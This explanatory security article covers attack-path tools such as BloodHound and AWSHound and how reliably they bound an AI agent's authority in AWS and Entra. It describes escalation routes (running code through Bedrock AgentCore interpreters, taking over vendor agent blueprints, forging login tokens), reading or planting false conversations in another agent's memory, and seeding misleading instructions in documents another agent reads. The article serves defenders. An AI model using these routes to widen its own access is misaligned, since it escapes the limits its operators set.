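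Control of SCCM is valuable because administrators use it to install software on other computers. In one SpecterOps test, the testers impersonated an SCCM administrator and installed their program on the workstation of someone who managed the company's backups. They then stole that person's browser session and entered the backup system without passing its multi-factor login.

ADPathFinder also works with SharpHound data alone, and NetSPI tells users that partial data is fine. This is convenient for a tester just starting, but a run without the other two collectors would finish normally and leave out J.REPORTER's path to SCCM. The analyst has to know that the company uses these systems and that collectors for them exist.

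### The costs of an open catalog

SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Library* lists 37 projects that extend BloodHound's attack paths to systems such as Salesforce and Google Cloud. PrivHound adds more than 40 edge types for attacks within a single Windows computer. SecretHound takes passwords and keys that scanners have found, for example in program code, and links them to the systems they open. SpecterOps would probably have taken longer to build all of this by itself.

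The projects in the library vary in quality. SpecterOps warns that it has not reviewed or audited any of the code, including projects by its own employees. Four of the 37 projects are proofs of concept, according to their developers. AtlassianHound's developer has tested it only on the cloud version of Atlassian's products, but expects it to work with the versions that companies run on their own servers. A badly designed edge can create false paths throughout the graph, because the search can combine it with every other edge.

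Projects can also fall behind. The library does not show when each project was last updated, and people can keep using a tool long after it is abandoned, as they did with PMapper. BloodHound also keeps changing, and its March 2026 release changed the required OpenGraph data format in a way that could break existing collectors.

SpecterOps also warns that a planned change to BloodHound Enterprise could make older versions of two of its collectors create duplicate nodes. If one copy of Alice's account has the incoming edges and the other has the outgoing edges, a search will stop at the first copy and miss any path through her account.

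SpecterOps maintains its official extensions but releases them separately from the collectors, and it tells users to check that the two are compatible before updating. For Jamf, it says that users also need the extensions for any connected systems, or BloodHound may not model the links between them correctly. SpecterOps offers its official extensions, with repair advice, to Enterprise customers, while users of the free edition rely on publicly available ones.

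Two companies with the same version of BloodHound can therefore have different edge catalogs. If both use SCCM but only one has loaded ConfigManBearPig's data, the same dangerous permission could appear as a path at only that company. A record of a clean result should include the extensions and collectors used, along with the BloodHound version. SpecterOps made extensions easier to find by adding a Marketplace to the Enterprise edition in September 2026 and to the free edition in November.

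The library lists no project for some systems, including OneLogin, a login service similar to Okta. In another SpecterOps test, the testers began in Active Directory and obtained a signing key from the software that connected it to OneLogin. They studied the software's code to learn how to forge login tokens, then impersonated an administrator with access to 56 AWS accounts. An analyst who had installed every extension in the library would still have needed to find the connection between Active Directory and OneLogin by hand.

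## What does "no path found" say about an AI agent's authority?

An AI agent that works in a company's systems needs an identity there, such as a service account or a cloud role. An attack-path tool can start a search from that identity just as it can from an employee's account. If the search finds no path to the payroll system, it shows only that no chain of modelled edges led from the agent's identity to payroll in that snapshot. The agent may still be able to reach payroll, because any such search gives only a lower bound on reachable authority.

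"No path found" is likely to be weaker evidence of limited authority for an agent than for a person. Agent platforms are new, so catalogs have few rules for them. Agents can also gain access by reading documents or by asking other agents for help, and identity graphs rarely record either.

### How to word the claim

Take an agent that processes invoices and runs as an AWS role named invoice-agent, in a company with 80 AWS accounts. An analyst collects data with AWSHound, SpecterOps' free AWS collector, and searches BloodHound for a path to a role named payroll-admin. If the search finds none, a correct report might read:

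> On 20 August 2026, BloodHound version X found no path of traversable edges from invoice-agent to payroll-admin. AWSHound version Y supplied the data from 79 of our 80 accounts, with all nine collectors switched on. The search followed 36 of the 156 edge types in AWSHound's catalog. It did not cover Bedrock, permissions inside Kubernetes, IAM Identity Center, or passwords and keys stored in settings, files or code.

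According to SpecterOps, if AWSHound cannot enter an account, it logs the failure and continues with the rest, so a path through that account would be missing from the graph. The collector for S3, Amazon's file storage, is off by default because it usually takes the most work, so the graph from a default run contains no storage buckets.

The version of AWSHound matters partly because the program contains a list of AWS operations. When a policy allows everything in one service, AWSHound uses this list to work out which operations the policy allows. Any operation that AWS introduced after the list was last updated would be missing.

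An outdated collector can stop new data about Microsoft systems from arriving. SpecterOps announced that BloodHound Enterprise would reject uploads from older versions of two collectors, AzureHound and OpenHound, starting with its November 2026 release. An analyst who missed the rejection could keep searching old data.

Whether a search finds a path also depends on the target. AWSHound draws an edge from a principal to each encryption key the principal can decrypt with, but none of its edges to keys is traversable, because decrypting data does not give an attacker a new identity. A search for a path from invoice-agent to the payroll key may therefore find nothing even if the agent can use that key. The analyst needs a separate query for direct access to keys, and another for stored settings, which AWSHound treats the same way.

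Some gaps add false paths instead of hiding real ones. If the analyst skips the collector for organization-wide policies, AWSHound cannot apply their limits and may draw edges for actions that AWS would refuse. When a permission depends on a condition that cannot be determined in advance, such as the network address of a future request, AWSHound assumes that the condition is met. But if it cannot collect a key's policy, it draws no edge for that key, which can hide a real path.

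### New ways to run code under a role

Bedrock is Amazon's platform for AI models, and its AgentCore service runs AI agents. An agent can send code to an AgentCore code interpreter, which runs it with the permissions of the interpreter's role. An attacker can exploit this by creating an interpreter with a more powerful role and running code in it. The attacker needs PassRole and permission to create an interpreter, start a session and run code. Datadog's library of escalation techniques, pathfinding.cloud, lists this technique as bedrock-001.

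Datadog Security Labs notes that PMapper misses bedrock-001. PMapper could hardly have covered this path, because its last release came more than three years before the AgentCore preview, which Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* dates to 16 July 2025. *AWS AgentCore* describes the service's interpreters as an overlooked escalation route.

The code interpreter is one of several AgentCore resources that can have a role. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* describes an alert that fires when someone creates an interpreter, an agent runtime, a browser or a harness with a role attached. A scanner rule that matched only the operations in bedrock-001 would miss the other three.

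The April 2026 benchmark by haitmg.pl included a different Bedrock technique, in which the attacker passes a role to a new Bedrock agent. Prowler, Cloudsplaining, PMapper and CloudFox missed it. Only cloud-audit, whose own catalog supplied the test case, found it. Prowler had added searches for the code-interpreter technique in version 5.18.0, but version 5.25.0, which the benchmark used, still missed the agent technique. A vendor's claim that its scanner "covers Bedrock" is therefore incomplete without a list of the techniques it detects.

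An attacker may also be able to use a code interpreter that already exists. AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore sets up an agent and a role for it. Unit 42 found that this default role lets the agent run code in every code interpreter in the account. Each interpreter has its own role, so an attacker who takes over one agent can look for an interpreter with more permissions and run code there. As with the Lambda function that the 40 developers could change, the interpreter already has its role, so the attack doesn't need PassRole and a rule for bedrock-001 would not match it.

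AWS told Unit 42 that companies should never use these default roles in production, and it added a warning to its documentation. A company that started with the toolkit as an experiment may still have them.

At launch, AWSHound could not show any of these Bedrock routes in full because it had no Bedrock collector. SpecterOps named Bedrock as a priority for later versions of AWSHound and, in its announcement of AWS support, for BloodHound Enterprise. BeyondTrust, a commercial competitor, already had some coverage. Its *Identity Security Insights 26.05* lists AgentCore runtimes and the data sources of Bedrock agents as new parts of its graph. Two companies with identical AWS accounts could therefore get different results for the same agent if they used different tools.

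The platform also keeps changing. AgentCore's credential providers supply agents with logins to other services. In June 2026, AWS let customers point a provider at a secret already stored in AWS Secrets Manager, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). A catalog completed in May would have no edge for this link. Somebody now has to check whether a person who can configure a provider could use it to obtain a secret they aren't allowed to read directly.

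### What BloodHound models for Microsoft's agents

Entra Agent ID gives AI agents their own identities. Datadog Security Labs explains that it extends Entra's existing system for applications. A blueprint is a template that holds the credentials and policies for a kind of agent. Each agent built from it gets an agent identity, a type of service principal (Entra's term for a program's account).

Microsoft made the service generally available on 1 May 2026, according to HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026). SpecterOps announced BloodHound support 88 days later, on 28 July. It took much longer to support the certificate attacks, but the new extension is a preview for the Enterprise edition, according to Kohler's *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026).

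One new edge type, AZAgent_ActsAs, covers agents that use someone else's identity. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an agent's maker can let it use their credentials. Suppose Tom, who manages his company's Azure databases, builds an agent that connects to them as him, and Nadia in sales is allowed to chat with it. Nadia has no access to the databases, but the agent may fetch records for her. If Tom lets anyone with the link use the agent without logging in, an outsider has the same route.

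Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, sets out what the extension covered at launch.

| Part of Microsoft's platform | What BloodHound models | What it does not yet create |
|---|---|---|
| Entra Agent ID | Blueprints, agent identities, who controls them, and their links to service principals | None listed |
| Copilot Studio | Agents, owners, who may use each agent, and use of the maker's credentials | Sharing of connections |
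| Power Automate, which runs automated workflows | Workflows, the connections they use, and workflows that start other workflows | Links from connections to identities, and permission only to run a workflow |
| Azure AI Foundry, a platform for building AI applications | Projects, and roles that apply to a whole Foundry account | Foundry agents and their identities, roles for a single project, and links between agents |

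The missing edge from connections to identities could hide a route that Shamir describes. An employee asks an agent for something, the agent starts a workflow, and the workflow acts through a connection that someone else set up. BloodHound can show that the workflow uses the connection, but a search that reached the connection would stop there, even if the connection gives access to the whole finance system.

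BloodHound draws AZAgent_ActsAs only if the collector confirms that the agent does not use its caller's own identity. If the collector can't tell, BloodHound draws no edge. Shamir defends this by arguing that an attack graph needs edges that security teams can trust. AWSHound, however, keeps the edge when a condition in an AWS policy is unknown. In a graph that combines both sets of data, an uncertain permission in AWS therefore usually counts as a path, but an uncertain agent credential in Entra does not.

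#### Paths that start outside the directory

A company may use an agent whose blueprint belongs to a software vendor. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) demonstrates that an attacker who takes over such a blueprint can add a new credential to it and then log in as any agent built from it, in any customer's Entra directory. A snapshot of one customer's directory would not show who controls the vendor's directory. A search from every employee's account could therefore find no path to the company's most powerful agent, even though an administrator at the vendor had one.

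Semperis points out that existing assumptions about permissions also carry over to agent identities, because these build on service principals and agents' user accounts build on ordinary user accounts. According to Microsoft's documentation, the Agent ID Administrator role covered only objects related to agents, but Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026) reports that people with this role could take over other service principals. A rule writer who relied on the documentation would have drawn edges from the role only to agents and missed those to other service principals.

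### Routes through documents and other agents

Many agents are built to read documents, which can contain passwords. If invoice-agent opens a maintenance guide that includes a database login, it can use that login. The graph has an edge for this only if someone has recorded both that the agent can read the guide and that the guide contains a working password.

AWSHound leaves out most places where such passwords turn up. It records who may read a stored setting but not its value. It also omits the code and environment variables of Lambda functions, and the user data of virtual machines, which often holds startup scripts. These exclusions make the collector safer to run, because its output would otherwise contain the company's secrets. But Art has noted that permission to list Lambda functions often reveals credentials in their environment variables.

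Unit 42's attack on AgentCore depended on a file of this kind. The default role let each agent read and change the memory of every other agent in the account, where AgentCore stores past conversations. An attacker still needed the memory's identifier, which is hard to guess. But the same role could download any container image (a package with a program and its files) in the account, and the target agent's image contained a text file with the identifier. The attack had three steps:

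1. Download the target agent's image.
2. Find the memory identifier in the text file.
3. Use it to read the target's conversations or plant false ones.

A graph tool could have drawn edges for the permissions in steps 1 and 3, but it would have needed the contents of the file to determine that step 2 would work.

An agent can also ask another agent to act for it. The default AgentCore role allows any agent to call any other, including one with higher privileges. If the invoice agent asks an HR agent for salary data, whether it gets the data depends on the HR agent's instructions and on how well the HR agent follows them. Bob depended on Alice in the same way in Miller and Shapiro's example.

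A tool's designers could add an edge from every agent to each agent it may call. This would be correct if every agent did whatever it was asked, but it would create many false paths if most of them refused. Omitting the edges would be correct only if agents always refused. Designers can't safely assume either, and they can't tell from the configuration data, which does not record how the HR agent responds to an unusual request.

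One agent can influence another without sending it a request. BeyondTrust's graph traces a Bedrock agent to the storage buckets that supply its reference material, and shows whether other principals can write to them. If the invoice agent can save files to a bucket that the HR agent reads, it could leave a document there with misleading instructions. An ordinary permission graph would show the first agent's write access and the second's read access, but no edge from the first agent to the second. Bishop's extra take-grant rules, which track information instead of rights, would connect them.

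### Can anyone set an upper limit on an agent's authority?

Suppose invoice-agent's role permits 30 operations. Three are known escalation steps, reviewers have judged 20 others harmless, and nobody has reviewed the remaining seven. The number of operations that might give the agent more authority is three if we count only the known steps, or ten if we also count the unreviewed operations.

| Method | Count | What the count means |
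|---|---|---|
| Count only the known steps | 3 | A minimum, if all three work in this account |
| Count everything that nobody has cleared | 10 | A maximum, if all 20 judgements are right |

The true number, E, satisfies 3 ≤ E ≤ 10 under both conditions. An attack-path tool uses only the three known steps. If the account has no role or function that those three could exploit, the tool will report no path, whatever the seven unreviewed operations allow. A reviewer who counts all ten would say that nobody has yet shown the agent to be contained, because any of the seven might lead to control of the account.

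The higher count produces more false alarms. If just one of the seven is a real escalation step, six of the ten operations on the list are harmless, and if none is, all seven are harmless. Removing the permissions for these harmless operations could stop the agent from doing its job.

Most of the seven are probably harmless, but it would be a mistake to assume that all of them are. The new techniques that Art announced in June 2026 came from operations that customers could already use.

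Reviewing the uncleared operations may take less work than the number of warnings suggests. With 200 agents in the same role, a report that listed every uncleared operation for every agent would have 1,400 extra warnings, but they would concern the same seven operations. Reviewing each operation once could clear most of them. Some, such as reading a setting that might contain a password, would need a separate check in each account.

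A complete review is impractical for an administrator with thousands of permitted operations, but an agent with a narrow job may have few enough to review them all. Suppose the company finds that invoice-agent never uses five of the seven unreviewed operations or any of the three known escalation steps, so it removes all eight. Reviewers then examine the two remaining unreviewed operations and judge them harmless. The role now has 22 permitted operations, and the reviewers believe none of them can lead to further access. Those 22 operations are an upper limit on the permissions the agent could gain, and that limit does not depend on a list of attacks.

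#### The remaining judgements

The limit now depends on 22 judgements of harmlessness, including the original 20. If each of the original 20 has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. At 5% each, it is about 64%. This calculation ignores the related mistakes that reviewers would make if they shared a mistaken belief about a service.

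A judgment that permissions are harmless must also cover their combinations. AWSHound has a composite edge for someone who can create a role, attach a policy to a role, and assume a role. In an account with no suitable role to exploit, none of these permissions is enough alone, but together they let the person create an administrator role and use it. A reviewer who considered each permission separately might judge all three harmless.

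Reviewers have to check whether the 20 cleared operations are harmless together, which checking them one at a time does not establish. Twenty operations can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Reviewers can skip combinations that include any of the ten uncleared operations, because the higher count already treats those ten as dangerous.

The judgements can also expire, as BadSuccessor showed, so the company would have to repeat the review when AWS changes one of the operations.

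### Limits that depend less on a catalog

Some controls block a whole class of actions, so they can stop techniques that nobody has published.

#### Denying PassRole

In many AWS attack techniques, the attacker passes a role to a new resource. Datadog groups these techniques together because they follow the same pattern whether the service is Lambda, Glue or Bedrock. If the company denies invoice-agent the PassRole permission, it blocks all of them, including those for services that AWS has not launched yet.

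This assumes that AWS will always require PassRole when someone assigns a role to a resource. It also doesn't cover techniques that work without PassRole. For example, an agent that can run code in an existing interpreter could still use that interpreter's role.

#### Permission boundaries

A permission boundary is a policy that sets the most a user or role may do. AWS allows an action only if both the boundary and the identity's ordinary policies permit it. A boundary that names the 22 approved operations would block everything else, even if an administrator later attached a broader policy to invoice-agent by mistake.

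In an example from SpecterOps, a software deployment role has a policy that allows it to create Lambda functions, change their code and pass any role. Its permissions boundary allows the first two actions and some logging, but does not mention PassRole. The role therefore cannot create a function that runs as an administrator, and AWSHound draws no PassRole edge.

But the same boundary allows the role to change the code of any existing function. If one of those functions runs as an administrator, the role can replace its code and gain administrator access the next time the function runs. This works because the boundary limits only what the role does itself, and the function acts with the permissions of its own role. A boundary therefore limits the authority a role can reach only if none of the operations it permits gives control of another identity.

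A boundary that allows everything in Bedrock would automatically allow any operations added to Bedrock later. The agent also must not be able to remove or edit the boundary, or to create another identity without one.

#### Organization-wide denials

AWS customers can set policies that limit every account in their organization or in a part of it. An action must be allowed at every level. A team that runs its own account cannot override a denial set at a higher level, so this control doesn't depend on each team configuring its agents correctly.

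If the company denies particular operations, it is again relying on a list being complete. For example, a policy that blocks creating code interpreters would not block AgentCore browsers. A policy that allows only approved services avoids this problem but is more likely to interfere with other teams' work. AWS also does not apply these policies to identities in the organization's management account, which controls the other accounts. An agent should therefore not run in the management account, and no role there should trust the agent's account.

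#### Separate accounts

The company could put the agent in its own AWS account. For many services, AWS is stricter about requests from another account. For example, either the identity's policy or the bucket's policy can allow access to an S3 bucket within the same account, but both must allow it when the request comes from another account. A single careless policy would then be less likely to open the payroll files to the agent.

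This assumes that nobody has set up access between the accounts. A role can trust an entire account, which SpecterOps notes can include identities created after the policy was written. Some roles trust everyone. haitmg.pl cites a published vulnerability in Harmonix on AWS, a software package that included a role any AWS account could assume.

SpecterOps built a demonstration in which an attacker crosses four accounts, starting as a user in a development account and ending in control of the whole organization. The attacker has to meet several conditions, such as having the right tags and an external ID, which the attacker reads from a stored setting. Each condition looks like sensible protection on its own. A separate account also doesn't protect a password in a document that the agent is allowed to read.

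#### Seeded test paths

A company can test its scanner by planting a known attack path and checking whether the scanner finds it. The labs from Datadog Security Labs suit this because each includes a script that carries out the attack. For invoice-agent, a tester would want at least one path through Bedrock and one through a chain of roles.

If the scanner misses an attack that worked when the script ran it, that is strong evidence of a problem with the scanner. Detecting the attack is weaker evidence that the scanner is reliable, because it might still miss the same technique in the company's 80 accounts, or another technique that has no lab.

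The same scripts could test the other controls. If a tester attaches invoice-agent's boundary to the role where a lab's attack begins, the script should fail. This tests how AWS behaves, so the result does not depend on whether a scanner interprets the boundary correctly. However, Datadog tells users to keep the labs away from production, preferably in a separate AWS organization. Organization-wide denials set by the tester's company would not apply there unless the tester copied them, so a lab attack that succeeds in the separate organization might fail in production. A mistake in a copied policy could also make the production controls look stronger than they are.
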